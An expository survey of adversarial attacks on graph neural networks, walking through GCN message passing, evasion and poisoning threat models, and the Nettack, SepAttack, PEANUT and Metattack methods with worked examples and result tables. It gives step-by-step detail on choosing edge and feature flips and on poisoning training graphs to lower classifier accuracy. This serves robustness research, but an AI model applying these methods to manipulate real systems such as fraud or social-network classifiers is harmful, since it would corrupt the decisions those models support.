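# Structural attacks on graph neural networks and the choice of attack objective

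## Graph neural networks and what an attacker can change

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data whose items are linked to one another. The usual example is a citation network, in which each node is a scientific paper and each edge is a citation between two papers. Each node also has a feature vector, typically ones and zeros that record which words of a fixed vocabulary occur in the paper. Some papers have a label, such as their research field, and node classification is the task of predicting the labels of the rest. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), which most experiments on attacks still use. They trained it with only 20 labelled papers per class, but with the features and links of every paper in the graph.

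Links help because papers mostly cite papers from their own field, a tendency known as homophily. The gain can be large. *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), a collection of datasets with baseline results, includes a graph of Amazon products in which an edge connects two products that customers buy together. A GCN reached 75.6% test accuracy on it, compared with 61.1% for a network that used only the product descriptions.

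The same dependence on links lets an attacker change a model's predictions by changing the links. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, pointed to fake friendships in social networks, and to fraudsters who hijack a few accounts to change a model's prediction about an account they do not control. They distinguished feature attacks, which alter the nodes' feature vectors, from structural attacks, which alter only the links.

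### Message passing and the GCN

Most GNNs work by message passing, which *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) set out as a general scheme. Every node v starts with a feature vector h_v. In each round the model computes a message from every neighbour, adds the messages up, and uses the sum to update h_v. After two rounds a node's vector depends on everything up to two links away.

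In a GCN the message is the neighbour's vector multiplied by a weight that depends on the two nodes' degrees, that is, on how many links each has. Let A be the adjacency matrix, the n by n table with a 1 where two nodes have a link and a 0 elsewhere, and let X hold the feature vectors, one per row. The two-layer GCN of Kipf and Welling is

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W₀ ) · W₁ ), where Â_uv = (A + I)_uv / √(d_u d_v).

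Adding the identity matrix I links every node to itself, so that its own features stay in the sum, and d_u is the number of links of node u, including this self-link. The product ÂX replaces each node's features with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' features. The matrices W₀ and W₁ hold the learned parameters, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second multiplication by Â applies the weighted sum again, and softmax turns the class scores into probabilities.

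A small example with six papers and two words shows what one edge can do. Papers 2, 3 and 4 are about databases and contain only the word "query", so their features are (1, 0). Papers 5 and 6 are about neural networks and contain only "neuron", so their features are (0, 1). Paper 1 is about databases but contains both words, so its features are (1, 1). The links are 1–2, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4 and 5–6. W₀ and W₁ are both the identity matrix, which keeps the arithmetic short and makes the first output the score for databases and the second the score for neural networks.

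With self-links included, paper 1 has degree 2 and paper 2 has degree 4. The first layer therefore gives paper 1 the vector (1, 1)/2 + (1, 0)/√8 = (0.854, 0.500). The second layer gives it the scores (0.844, 0.375), so the model correctly predicts databases.

Now an attacker adds a link between papers 1 and 5, which raises both their degrees to 3. The first layer's result for paper 1 becomes (1, 1)/3 + (1, 0)/√12 + (0, 1)/3 = (0.622, 0.667), and the second layer's result becomes (0.641, 0.664), so the model now predicts neural networks. The prediction changes partly because paper 5 brings in the wrong word and partly because the extra link reduces the weight of everything paper 1 had before. Paper 5 also has fewer links than paper 2, so it has a larger weight in the first sum, 0.333 compared with 0.289.

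The attacker can weaken the prediction for paper 1 without changing paper 1 or its links. If the attacker instead links papers 2 and 5, paper 5's features reach paper 1 through paper 2. The model still predicts databases for paper 1, but the lead of databases over neural networks drops from 0.469 to 0.303.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, wrote the attacker's changes as a matrix P of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every entry of A to flip. For an undirected graph the problem is

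maximise L( f_θ(A ⊕ P, X), y ) over P, subject to Σ_{u<v} P_uv ≤ Δ.

Here f_θ is the GNN with parameters θ, y holds the true labels, and L is a loss that grows as the predictions get worse. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", so a flip removes an edge if it exists and adds it if it does not. The budget Δ is the largest number of flips allowed, often stated as a fraction ε of the graph's edges. Flipping an undirected edge changes two entries of A, so some papers write the same limit as 2Δ. Many attacks add other restrictions, such as a limit on how far node degrees may shift, because a small budget alone does not make a change hard to notice.

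The attacker's problem is hard because there are so many combinations of flips to choose from. A graph of 2,800 nodes has 2,800 × 2,799 / 2 = 3,918,600 pairs of nodes, and each pair is a possible flip. If one run of the model takes a millisecond, an attacker can try every single flip in a little over an hour, but trying every combination of two flips would take about 240 years. One percent of the edges of Cora ML, a citation graph of roughly this size, is 79 flips, which can be chosen in more than 10⁴⁰⁰ ways. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) gives the general growth rate as n to the power 2Δ, for n nodes and Δ flips. Nobody solves the problem exactly at realistic sizes, so published attacks approximate the solution in different ways.

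### Threat models

When the attacker acts makes a great difference. In an evasion attack the model has finished training on the clean graph, θ is fixed, and the attacker changes the graph on which it makes predictions. In a poisoning attack the changes come first and the model trains on the altered graph. The parameters then depend on P:

θ* = the θ that minimises L_train( f_θ(A ⊕ P, X), y ).

In a poisoning attack, the attacker has to maximise a loss that is known only after training on the altered graph. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, and it is usually harder than computing an evasion attack. One shortcut is to compute an evasion attack and train a new model on the altered graph.

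Researchers disagree about which setting to study. In transductive learning, the nodes to classify are already in the graph during training. Zügner and colleagues argued that evasion is unrealistic there, since the owner would retrain on the manipulated graph. In inductive learning, new nodes arrive after training. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) uses the inductive setting for its evasion attacks because a transductive model could become perfectly robust by memorising the clean graph. That objection seems right for evasion, but it does not apply to poisoning, where the model has no clean graph to memorise.

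Attacks also differ in how many nodes they aim at. In a targeted attack, sometimes called local, the attacker tries to change the prediction for one node and has a budget for that node alone, often a fraction of its degree. In a global attack, the attacker tries to lower accuracy over many nodes, usually the whole test set, with one shared budget, and so must also decide which nodes to use flips on.

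Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, define a white-box attacker as one with full access to the model's parameters and the labels. A grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model, and trains a surrogate, hoping that flips that work against the surrogate will also work against the victim model. A black-box attacker has neither parameters nor labels. Other papers use these terms differently. Akhondzadeh and colleagues call their method black-box because it only needs to run the model and score the output, although it computes that score from true labels. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) classifies all poisoning as black-box because the attacker acts before the model's parameters exist.

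Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but defenders study white-box attacks to learn how much damage an attack could do. The worst-case accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any graph that an attacker could produce within the budget. An attack finds one of these graphs, so the model's accuracy on it, called the adversarial accuracy, is only an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy. Geisler and colleagues ran four attacks on a GCN for Cora ML with a budget of 10% of the edges. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to between 62.2% and 66.2%, depending on the attack. The worst-case accuracy for that model is therefore at most about 62%, and it may be a good deal lower.

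A lower bound on robustness needs a certificate, a proof that no change within the budget can alter a given prediction, and Geisler and colleagues doubted that the available certificates could scale to large graphs. In practice defenders mostly have the upper bound, which comes from an attack and is less informative when that attack is weak. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) designed white-box attacks against seven published defences and found that most of them, which had looked good under weaker attacks, were little or no better than an undefended model.

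### Margins, losses and the missing gradient

For each node, the last layer of a GNN produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits z, and softmax turns them into probabilities p that add up to one. The margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score, and it is negative when the model misclassifies the node. Papers compute it from either logits or probabilities. The logit margin is unbounded, while the probability margin lies between −1 and 1. The two margins have the same sign but can rank nodes differently when there are more than two classes.

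Cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the true class. It is near zero for a confident correct prediction and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The 0/1 loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so its average over the nodes is one minus the accuracy. In the six-paper graph, the added link to paper 5 changes these quantities for paper 1 as follows.

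| Paper 1 | Clean graph | With link 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (databases, neural networks) | 0.844, 0.375 | 0.641, 0.664 |
| Probability of the true class | 0.615 | 0.494 |
| Logit margin | 0.469 | −0.023 |
| Probability margin | 0.230 | −0.012 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.486 | 0.705 |
| 0/1 loss | 0 | 1 |

An attacker who wants to lower accuracy would ideally maximise the 0/1 loss, but many attacks choose their flips with gradients, which measure how fast a loss changes as an entry of A changes slightly. If the link between papers 1 and 5 could have any weight between 0 and 1, the logit margin would fall to 0.139 at a weight of 0.5 and reach zero at a weight of roughly 0.9. The 0/1 loss would stay at 0 until then and jump to 1. Its gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so an attacker can't use it to tell that adding this link would help. The margin and the cross-entropy change as the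 weight increases, so the attacker can use their gradients to choose flips.

For this reason, gradient-based attacks optimise a surrogate loss, a differentiable function used in place of the real objective. (A surrogate model, by contrast, stands in for a victim model that the attacker cannot inspect.) Cross-entropy is the traditional choice of loss, even though an attacker can keep increasing it by making wrong predictions more wrong.

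It helps to distinguish an attack's objective, surrogate loss and optimiser. The objective is what the attacker wants, such as misclassifying as many test nodes as possible. The surrogate loss is the formula that replaces the objective during the search. The optimiser is the procedure that chooses which edges to flip. It may pick the edge that looks best at each step, adjust fractional edge weights by gradient steps and round them at the end, or combine and mutate whole sets of flips. A new attack often changes both the loss and the optimiser, so if it beats an older attack, we can't tell from the comparison which change was responsible. Finding out requires varying one while keeping the other fixed. An optimiser that needs no gradient can also use accuracy itself instead of a surrogate, as Akhondzadeh and colleagues do.

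### The datasets

Six graphs recur in the experiments. Five are citation networks, and the sixth, Products, is the Amazon co-purchase graph, where the task is to classify products into 47 categories. The node and edge counts below come from Zügner and colleagues for Cora ML, from Kipf and Welling for Citeseer and PubMed, and from *Open Graph Benchmark* for the three large graphs. The last column is n(n − 1)/2, the number of undirected edges an attacker could flip.

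| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Possible flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 3.9 million |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 5.5 million |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 194 million |
| ogbn-arXiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 14.3 billion |
| Products | 2,449,029 | 61,859,140 | 3.0 trillion |
| Papers100M | 111,059,956 | 1,615,685,872 | 6.2 quadrillion |

The reported sizes of the small graphs vary between papers. For example, Zügner and colleagues kept only the largest connected part of Citeseer, which has 2,110 nodes. Cora, with 2,708 nodes, is a different dataset from Cora ML.

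The small graphs also have known faults. *Open Graph Benchmark* cites an audit in which 42% of the nodes in Cora and 62% of those in Citeseer leaked information between their features and their labels. Yet most early attacks were run only on graphs of this size. Researchers often treated PubMed as a large graph, partly because an attack that stores PubMed's full adjacency matrix needs around 20 GB of memory.

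## Nettack and other attacks on linear models

Zügner and colleagues presented Nettack, a targeted attack, in the first study of attacks on graphs whose nodes have features. The attacker picks one target node and may flip both edges and features, where flipping a feature means adding a word to a paper or removing one. Each flip of either kind uses one unit of the budget. Zügner and colleagues were mainly interested in poisoning, but they avoided the bilevel problem by choosing the flips against a simple surrogate model with fixed parameters. They then trained the victim model on the altered graph to see whether the flips still worked.

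### A GCN without its nonlinearity

The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU. The two weight matrices then merge into a single matrix W = W₀W₁, and the model becomes

Z = softmax( Â² X W ).

Row t of Â² gives the weight of each node in the logits of node t, which is zero for nodes more than two links away. Each row of W gives the evidence that one word provides for each class. A node's logits are therefore a sum over the words in nearby papers, with each word's evidence multiplied by its paper's weight. The attacker trains W once on the clean graph.

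Let s_c be the target's logit for class c in this surrogate, and let y be its original class. Nettack maximises the surrogate loss

L = (max over c ≠ y of s_c) − s_y.

This is the logit margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive when the surrogate misclassifies the target. Zügner and colleagues first stated the problem in log-probabilities. A node's log-probabilities are its logits minus the same number for every class, so the difference between two classes doesn't change and the attacker can leave softmax out.

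The logit gap suits an attack on one node because the whole budget goes to that node. Every flip that raises the gap either brings the target closer to misclassification or pushes it further past the decision boundary. In a global attack, flips of the second kind are wasted, and an attacker who maximises the sum of the gaps may keep using flips on nodes that the model already misclassifies. In a targeted attack, any flips left after the target is misclassified have no other use. They may even help, because the victim model differs from the surrogate and a larger gap on the surrogate leaves more margin for that difference.

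### Choosing the flips

Even with a linear model, finding the exact best combination of flips takes too much computation, so Nettack chooses flips greedily. At each step, the attacker computes the loss that would result from each allowed edge or feature flip, makes the best flip, and repeats until the budget runs out.

In the six-paper graph introduced above, no number is ever negative, so the ReLU has no effect and the model is already linear. The table shows four changes an attacker could make to mislead the model about paper 1. The last column gives the loss predicted from the gradient at the clean graph.

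| Change | Surrogate loss afterwards | Prediction from the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.469 | |
| Add link 1–5 | 0.023 | 0.486 |
| Delete link 1–2 | 0.000 | −0.312 |
| Remove "query" from paper 1 | −0.094 | −0.094 |
| Add link 2–5 | −0.303 | −0.238 |

Nettack would add the link between papers 1 and 5. The gradient leads to the same first choice, but it ranks deleting link 1–2 last of the four flips, although that deletion is actually the second best. The gradient is unreliable here because flipping a link changes its weight by a whole unit, and dividing by node degrees makes the effect highly nonlinear. Zügner and colleagues saw the same problem in real data, where the gradient for an edge was often a poor guide to the actual change in loss and sometimes had the wrong sign. For feature flips the gradient is exact, because the logits are linear in X.

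Computing the exact loss for thousands of candidate edges would be slow if each one required a run of the whole model. It doesn't, as one can see by writing out a single entry of Â², with B = A + I:

[Â²]_tv = ( 1 / √(d_t d_v) ) · Σ_k B_tk B_kv / d_k.

The sum runs over the nodes k that connect t to v in two steps. Flipping the edge between nodes m and n changes their degrees and their entry in B. Only the terms for k = m and k = n can change, along with the factor in front of the sum if t or v is m or n. The attacker can therefore update the sum by subtracting two old terms and adding two new ones, which takes constant time regardless of the graph's size.

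The total running time grows as Δ · a · (n · h + D), where a is the number of nodes the attacker controls, h is the number of nodes within two links of the target, and D is the number of words. If the attacker controls only the target, each step involves at most n − 1 candidate edges. That is 2,809 on Cora ML, compared with 3.9 million possible flips in the whole graph, and would be 2.4 million on Products. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) concluded that Nettack takes too long on large graphs and described a faster successor, Fasttack, whose designers studied which flips Nettack tends to make. Geisler and colleagues later compared Nettack with a targeted version of their own attack for large graphs.

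### Direct attacks, influence attacks and unnoticeable changes

Zügner and colleagues distinguished the target from the nodes the attacker controls. In a direct attack, the attacker controls the target itself and can change its words and links. In an influence attack, the attacker controls only other nodes, and every flip must involve one of them. Flipping the link between papers 2 and 5 is an example of an influence attack, and it is the weakest of the four changes in the table.

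Nettack is also meant to make changes that someone inspecting the graph would not notice. People cannot check a citation network of thousands of papers by eye, as they can a photograph, so Nettack adds two tests to the budget and considers only flips that pass both.

The first test checks whether the attack has changed the distribution of node degrees. In many real networks, the number of nodes with degree x falls roughly as a power of x. The test fits a power law to the degrees before the attack, to the degrees after it, and to both sets together. If one shared power law explains the data almost as well as two separate ones, the attack has hardly changed the distribution. Statisticians usually call two distributions different when the test statistic exceeds 3.84. Zügner and colleagues set the limit at 0.004, which is so strict that two samples from the same power law would fail 95% of the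 time. The attacker can also update this statistic in constant time, since a flip changes only two degrees.

This is a strict test of the whole graph, but it measures little about any single node. The statistic depends on the number of nodes above a minimum degree and the sum of the logarithms of their degrees, not on which nodes the new links join. The test could therefore accept a change that makes a paper cite three papers from a distant field, even though the paper's author might find those citations odd.

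The second test concerns words. Removing a word is always allowed, because it cannot create a strange combination. To decide whether an attacker may add word i to a paper, the test starts from a random word already in the paper and moves to a random word that occurs with it somewhere in the graph. If S is the set of words in the paper, d_j is the number of words that occur with word j, and E_ij is 1 when i and j occur together, the probability of reaching i is

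p(i) = (1/|S|) · Σ_{j in S} E_ij / d_j.

The attacker may add the word if this probability is more than half of its maximum possible value. Very common words add little to the probability because they occur with almost every other word and so have a large d_j.

The words that Nettack changed in papers about neural networks show the effect. With the test, the most frequent changes involved words such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian". Without it, they included "david", which appeared in no paper of that class. The attack still succeeded with both tests in place.

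### What Nettack achieved

The experiments used Cora ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links. For each of five random splits, Zügner and colleagues chose 40 targets that the surrogate classified correctly: the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and twenty at random. The budget for each target was its degree plus two. The table shows the percentage of targets that the victim model still classified correctly after training on the altered graph.

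| Attack | GCN, Cora ML | GCN, Citeseer | GCN, PolBlogs | DeepWalk, Cora ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 88 | 93 | 82 |
| Nettack, direct | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Gradient (FGSM) | 3 | 7 | 41 | 10 |
| Random links | 61 | 60 | 36 | 46 |
| Nettack, influence | 67 | 62 | 86 | 59 |

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a simple attack from image classification that follows the gradient. The random attack links the target to nodes with different labels. DeepWalk learns a vector for each node from random walks on the graph, without using features. In the influence attack, the attacker controlled five random neighbours of the target.

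The direct attack caused the GCN to misclassify almost every target, which suggests that dropping the ReLU does little to weaken the attack. It was less effective against Column Networks, another kind of GNN, which still classified 17% of targets correctly on Cora ML and 47% on PolBlogs. Zügner and colleagues attributed the weaker results of FGSM to its gradients. On the two citation graphs, though, FGSM did nearly as well as computing the exact loss. It did much worse than the exact loss on PolBlogs, where even random links did more damage than FGSM.

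The budget was generous, since the average node in Cora ML has between five and six links and an attacker could delete all of them and still add two. Nodes with more than 100 links were only slightly harder to attack. After the attack, 5% of them were still classified correctly, compared with 0.3% of nodes with at most five links. But the budget for such a well-connected node was over 100 flips, so we can't infer from this result how hard it is to mislead a model about one with only a few flips.

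Edge flips increased the surrogate loss more than feature flips did. Nettack was strongest when it could use both, and then it needed about three changes on average to make the surrogate misclassify a target. Edge flips may have more effect because, in the linear model, a feature flip changes the evidence from one word in one paper, whereas a new edge adds all the words of another paper and some from that paper's neighbours, and reduces the weight of the existing words.

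The attacker does not need to see the whole graph either. When Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack only the 10% of Cora ML closest to the target, direct attacks still did considerable damage, while influence attacks needed about 75% of the graph. Ngo and colleagues still found Nettack among the strongest targeted attacks in their 2026 benchmark.

### SepAttack and the best feature perturbation

A linear model also lets us write the best attack on features as a formula. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) derived one in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* for an attacker who can change the features of every node but none of the edges. If the attacker adds a matrix M to the features, the logits of a linear GCN with L layers change by Â^L M W. They defined the best M as the one that maximizes the largest singular value of this change when the squares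 of the entries of M add up to at most γ. When features are ones and zeros, that sum is the number of flipped entries.

The answer is

M = √γ · v wᵀ,

where v has length 1 and its entry for each node is proportional to the square root of the node's degree, counting the self-link. The vector w is the direction in the space of words that W stretches the most. The reason is short. Multiplying by Â^L can never make a vector longer, and it leaves v unchanged, so an attacker who spreads the perturbation over the nodes according to v loses nothing on the way through the graph. Choosing w then gets the most out of the weights. The graph alone determines v and the weights alone determine w, which is why Mafi and colleagues call the result a separation principle and the attack SepAttack.

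They tested whether both factors matter by replacing each with a random vector. On Cora ML with real-valued features and a budget of √γ = 10, SepAttack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary GCN with ReLU from 85.5% to 28.1%. Accuracy was 85.4% with a random direction in word space and 74.3% with a random distribution over nodes.

However, the perturbation is only optimal for the problem in the theorem. In the same work, an attack that took 40 gradient steps lowered accuracy on Cora ML by 76.2 percentage points, compared with 57.4 for SepAttack, and it was also stronger on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. One reason may be the ReLU. Mafi and colleagues state that the linear optimum is an upper bound on the change that any feature attack can cause in the real GCN, but this is not true in general. A counterexample is a network with one input x and two hidden units, which receive x and −x and are summed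 to give the output. Without the ReLU the output is always zero, so the bound is zero, but with the ReLU the output is |x|, which an attack can change. Another reason is that the theorem maximises how far the logits move, while accuracy depends on which way they move.

For a single target, Mafi and colleagues replaced that objective with the same logit gap that Nettack uses. The attack then ranks the possible feature flips by a score. For adding word j to paper i, with c as the strongest wrong class, the score is

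[Â²]_ti · ( W_jc − W_jy ),

and removing a word has the same score with the opposite sign. They ran the attack on 40 targets with five random seeds, and allowed between one and five feature flips per target. The table gives the results for direct attacks with five flips.

| Attack | Success on Cora | Success on Citeseer | Time per target on Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack | 23.0% | 19.5% | 5 ms |
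| Nettack | 19.5% | 10.5% | 352 ms |
| IG-Attack | 13.0% | 6.0% | 154 s |

*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) introduced IG-Attack, which uses integrated gradients. These average the gradient over a series of intermediate inputs, which reduces the error from computing it only at the starting point.

Nettack misled the GCN on 99% of its targets in 2018, but on only 19.5% in the comparison by Mafi and colleagues. They do not explain the difference, but it comes from the set-ups. Their comparison allowed only feature flips, and at most five of them, while the original experiments also allowed edge flips and gave each target a budget that grew with its degree. The results for DeepWalk suggest that the missing edge flips matter most. DeepWalk does not use features, so Zügner and colleagues attacked it with edge flips alone, and only 2% of the targets on Cora ML were still classified correctly.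 The lower figure therefore shows how weak a few feature flips are, not that Nettack as a whole has become less effective.

SepAttack and Nettack also differ less than they appear to. On Cora, the difference is 46 successes against 39 out of 200 attempts (forty targets with five seeds each). More importantly, the score above is the same formula that Nettack used for feature flips. Because the logits are linear in the features, one flip does not change the score of another as long as the strongest wrong class stays the same. Picking the five best flips at once then gives the same result as picking them one at a time.

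SepAttack and Nettack use the same loss and ranking formula, so the difference in their success must come from elsewhere. SepAttack takes W from the victim's weights, whereas Nettack trains a separate surrogate and, in its original form, also excludes words that fail the co-occurrence test. No experiment in the paper separates these effects. The speed advantage is useful in practice, but it applies only to feature flips. Edge flips change Â itself, so their effects interact, and Mafi and colleagues leave them to future work.

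### PEANUT and large changes that alter no prediction

Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, used a linear model for a different kind of structural attack. Their attacker adds new nodes to the graph after training, much as someone might open fake accounts on a social network, and leaves all existing links unchanged. The new nodes have no features at first, and their links to existing nodes can have fractional weights. The attacker needs no labels or gradients and runs the victim model only once.

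The objective is to change the output vectors of the existing nodes as much as possible. Let S be the normalised adjacency matrix, this time without self-links, and let C hold the weights of the links between existing and new nodes. In two steps, information can now travel from one existing node to a new node and on to another existing node. This adds C Cᵀ to S², so the outputs of a two-layer linear model change by

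C Cᵀ X W.

If the squares of the entries of C add up to at most Δ², the largest change comes from C = Δ · u rᵀ, where u is the eigenvector of H Hᵀ with the largest eigenvalue, H = XW, and r is any vector of length 1. An attacker who does not know W can approximate H with the victim's outputs, which requires running the model only once.

A large change in the outputs may not change any prediction, because the predicted class depends only on which score is highest. In the six-paper graph, paper 1 scores 0.844 for databases and 0.375 for neural networks. Doubling both scores moves the output by a distance of 0.92, and the model still predicts databases. Lowering the first score by 0.24 and raising the second by the same amount moves the output by only 0.34, but the prediction changes. Without labels, the attacker also can't tell whether a change pushes a node towards the wrong class or makes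 a correct prediction more confident. Kohli and Sikdar observed this when attacking models that classify whole graphs. On two of the six datasets in particular, a larger budget did not always lower accuracy further, which they attributed to extra weight on the correct class.

The attack can still greatly damage node classification. With the optimal C, the change at node i is Δ² · u_i · (uᵀH), so every node receives the same vector of class scores, multiplied by its own entry in u. If most entries have the same sign, the attack pushes most nodes towards the same class and succeeds for all the nodes that belong to other classes.

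The most extreme results fit this explanation. When the attacker could alter the normalised matrix directly, two new nodes were enough to reduce accuracy on Cora from 86.9% to 27.7%, and adding 270 nodes reduced it no further. The macro F1 score, which averages a measure of precision and recall over the seven classes, fell to 6.2%. A model that assigned every paper to a single class making up 27.7% of the test set would get the same two scores.

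Attackers would more often have to work through the ordinary adjacency matrix, where the model normalises the new links itself. The attack then needed many more nodes, since adding 27 to Cora lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, while adding 135 lowered it by 41.6. But 135 new nodes with random link weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, more than any of the four earlier injection attacks in the comparison. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from attaching so many weighted links, and less from the choice of eigenvector.

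## Metattack and GraD: poisoning the training graph

Poisoning is a bilevel problem because the victim model learns its weights from the altered graph. Nettack avoids this problem by choosing edge flips for a surrogate with fixed weights. Zügner and Günnemann addressed it directly in Metattack, the first poisoning attack designed to lower a GNN's accuracy over the whole graph.

### How a flip acts through the weights

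The six-paper graph shows why the training step matters. Suppose that papers 1 and 6 have labels (databases and neural networks) and the model must predict the other four. The victim is the linear model softmax(Â²XW). It starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, with a learning rate of 1, on the summed cross-entropy of the two labelled papers. Let h_i be paper i's row of Â²X. Both classes start with probability ½, so after the step each word's weight for databases minus its weight for neural networks is

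w = h₁ − h₆.

On the clean graph, w is (0.844, −0.625), so "query" is evidence for databases and "neuron" for neural networks. The model correctly predicts neural networks for paper 5, with a lead of 0.625.

The attacker now deletes link 1–2 and adds link 1–5. With the old weights, the model still classifies paper 5 correctly by a lead of 0.416. But if the victim trains on the altered graph, w becomes (0.25, 0). Papers 1 and 6 both contain "neuron", and paper 5 is now the only neighbour of each, so the word no longer helps to tell the two labelled papers apart. Paper 5 receives part of the "query" feature from paper 1, so the retrained model misclassifies it as a databases paper. An attacker who tested these two flips on the original trained model would have found no new errors.

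### Differentiating through training

Metattack estimates such effects with meta-gradients. A meta-gradient is the derivative of a loss after training with respect to something fixed before training, and researchers had mostly used it to tune settings such as the learning rate. Zügner and Günnemann treated the adjacency matrix as the setting to tune. Suppose the surrogate starts from θ₀ and takes T gradient steps with learning rate α:

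θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α ∇_θ L_train(θ_t, A).

The derivative of the attacker's loss L then has two parts:

dL/dA = ∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂θ_T) · (dθ_T/dA).

The first part is the effect of an edge on the predictions when the weights stay the same, which is all that an evasion attacker needs. The second is the effect of the edge on the weights. The attacker obtains it by differentiating every training step in turn:

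dθ_{t+1}/dA = dθ_t/dA − α · d/dA [ ∇_θ L_train(θ_t, A) ].

The initial weights do not depend on the graph, so this recursion starts from zero.

Each entry of dL/dA estimates how much L would rise if the edge's weight increased. Deleting an edge lowers its weight, so the sign has to change for edges that already exist. The score of a possible flip is therefore

S_uv = (1 − 2A_uv) · (dL/dA)_uv.

To choose one flip, the attacker draws random initial weights, trains the surrogate for 100 steps, computes all the scores and makes the flip with the highest score. The attacker skips any flip that would leave a node without links or fail Nettack's test on the degree distribution. The attacker then repeats the whole procedure on the altered graph. A 5% budget on Cora ML allows 399 flips, which require 399 training runs.

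Metattack uses the same linear GCN surrogate as Nettack but keeps the softmax. Unlike Nettack, it has to estimate the effects of edge flips from gradients, despite the errors in these estimates, because computing the exact effects would require training a separate model for each of the 3.9 million possible flips.

### A loss for nodes without labels

The attacker wants the model to fail on the unlabelled nodes but does not know their labels, so Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes for the loss on those nodes. In Meta-Train, L is the cross-entropy on the labelled nodes, because a model with a high training error will usually do badly elsewhere too. But a model can fit its labelled nodes and still fail on the rest, and the Meta-Train loss does not measure that kind of damage.

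In Meta-Self, the attacker trains the surrogate on the clean graph and records its predictions for the unlabelled nodes. These pseudo-labels replace the true labels in L. The surrogate still trains only on the real labels, and the pseudo-labels are used only to estimate the damage after training. With 10% of the nodes labelled, as in these experiments, Meta-Self measures the loss on the nodes the attacker cares about, which are nine times as many as Meta-Train uses.

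The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary GCN trained on the altered graph, with a budget of 5% of the edges. DICE is a random baseline that uses the true labels of all nodes to delete edges within classes and add edges between classes. The first-order attack uses only the first part of the meta-gradient.

| Attack | Cora ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 71.5% | 93.6% |
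| DICE | 82.0% | 71.1% | 88.8% |
| First-order | 82.8% | 71.7% | 92.2% |
| Meta-Train | 78.0% | 69.7% | 83.7% |
| Meta-Self | 75.5% | 65.4% | 77.5% |
| Meta-gradient with true labels | 79.0% | 65.8% | 74.4% |

After the attack on Citeseer, the GCN did worse than a logistic regression that ignored the links. About 80% of Meta-Self's flips on Cora ML added edges, mostly between nodes of different classes. DICE also adds edges between classes and has better information about the labels, yet it did far less damage, so the damage depends heavily on which nodes the new edges join.

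Meta-Self was not always stronger than Meta-Train. At a budget of 1%, neither had much effect on the GCN on the citation graphs. At 10%, Meta-Train was stronger on Cora ML (62.7% accuracy, compared with 65.5% under Meta-Self) and on PolBlogs, but much weaker on Citeseer.

In the last row of the table, using the true labels oddly strengthened the attack on PolBlogs but weakened it on Cora ML. Cross-entropy may be part of the reason. With true labels, some nodes are misclassified from the start and already have a high loss, whereas the pseudo-labels all match the surrogate's predictions on the clean graph.

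### What retraining contributes

Zügner and Günnemann separated the effect of the altered graph from that of the altered weights. They let Metattack change 25% of the edges of Cora ML, then swapped the weights of a model trained on the clean graph and one trained on the poisoned graph. The clean-trained weights gave 85% accuracy on the clean graph and 83% on the poisoned one, while the poisoned weights gave only 52% on the clean graph. Nearly all the damage was therefore in the weights, as in the six-paper example, and the same edge changes would have been almost useless for evasion.

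The attacker can account for this by retraining the surrogate after each flip, differentiating through the training steps, or both. The first-order attack takes its gradient from a trained surrogate but treats the weights as constants, and in the table it barely lowered accuracy. Retraining therefore seems to help little without the second part of the meta-gradient.

*Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (Yoon, In and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of Metattack that trains the surrogate once and then keeps its weights fixed. This version was clearly weaker than the original on Citeseer. It lacks both the retraining and the derivative through training, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

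Yoon and colleagues also counted where the flips occurred when the budget was 5% of Citeseer's edges. The table compares Metattack with projected gradient descent (described in the next section), which here used cross-entropy and no meta-gradients. The counts are averages over several runs.

| Flips between | Metattack | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelled nodes | 4.5 | 4.0 |
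| A labelled and an unlabelled node | 177.5 | 54.0 |
| Two unlabelled nodes | 0.5 | 121.5 |

About 81% of all node pairs consist of two unlabelled nodes, but Metattack almost never selected one of these pairs. Yoon and colleagues traced the pattern to the second part of the meta-gradient. The surrogate trains only on labelled nodes, so links near those nodes affect its weights most.

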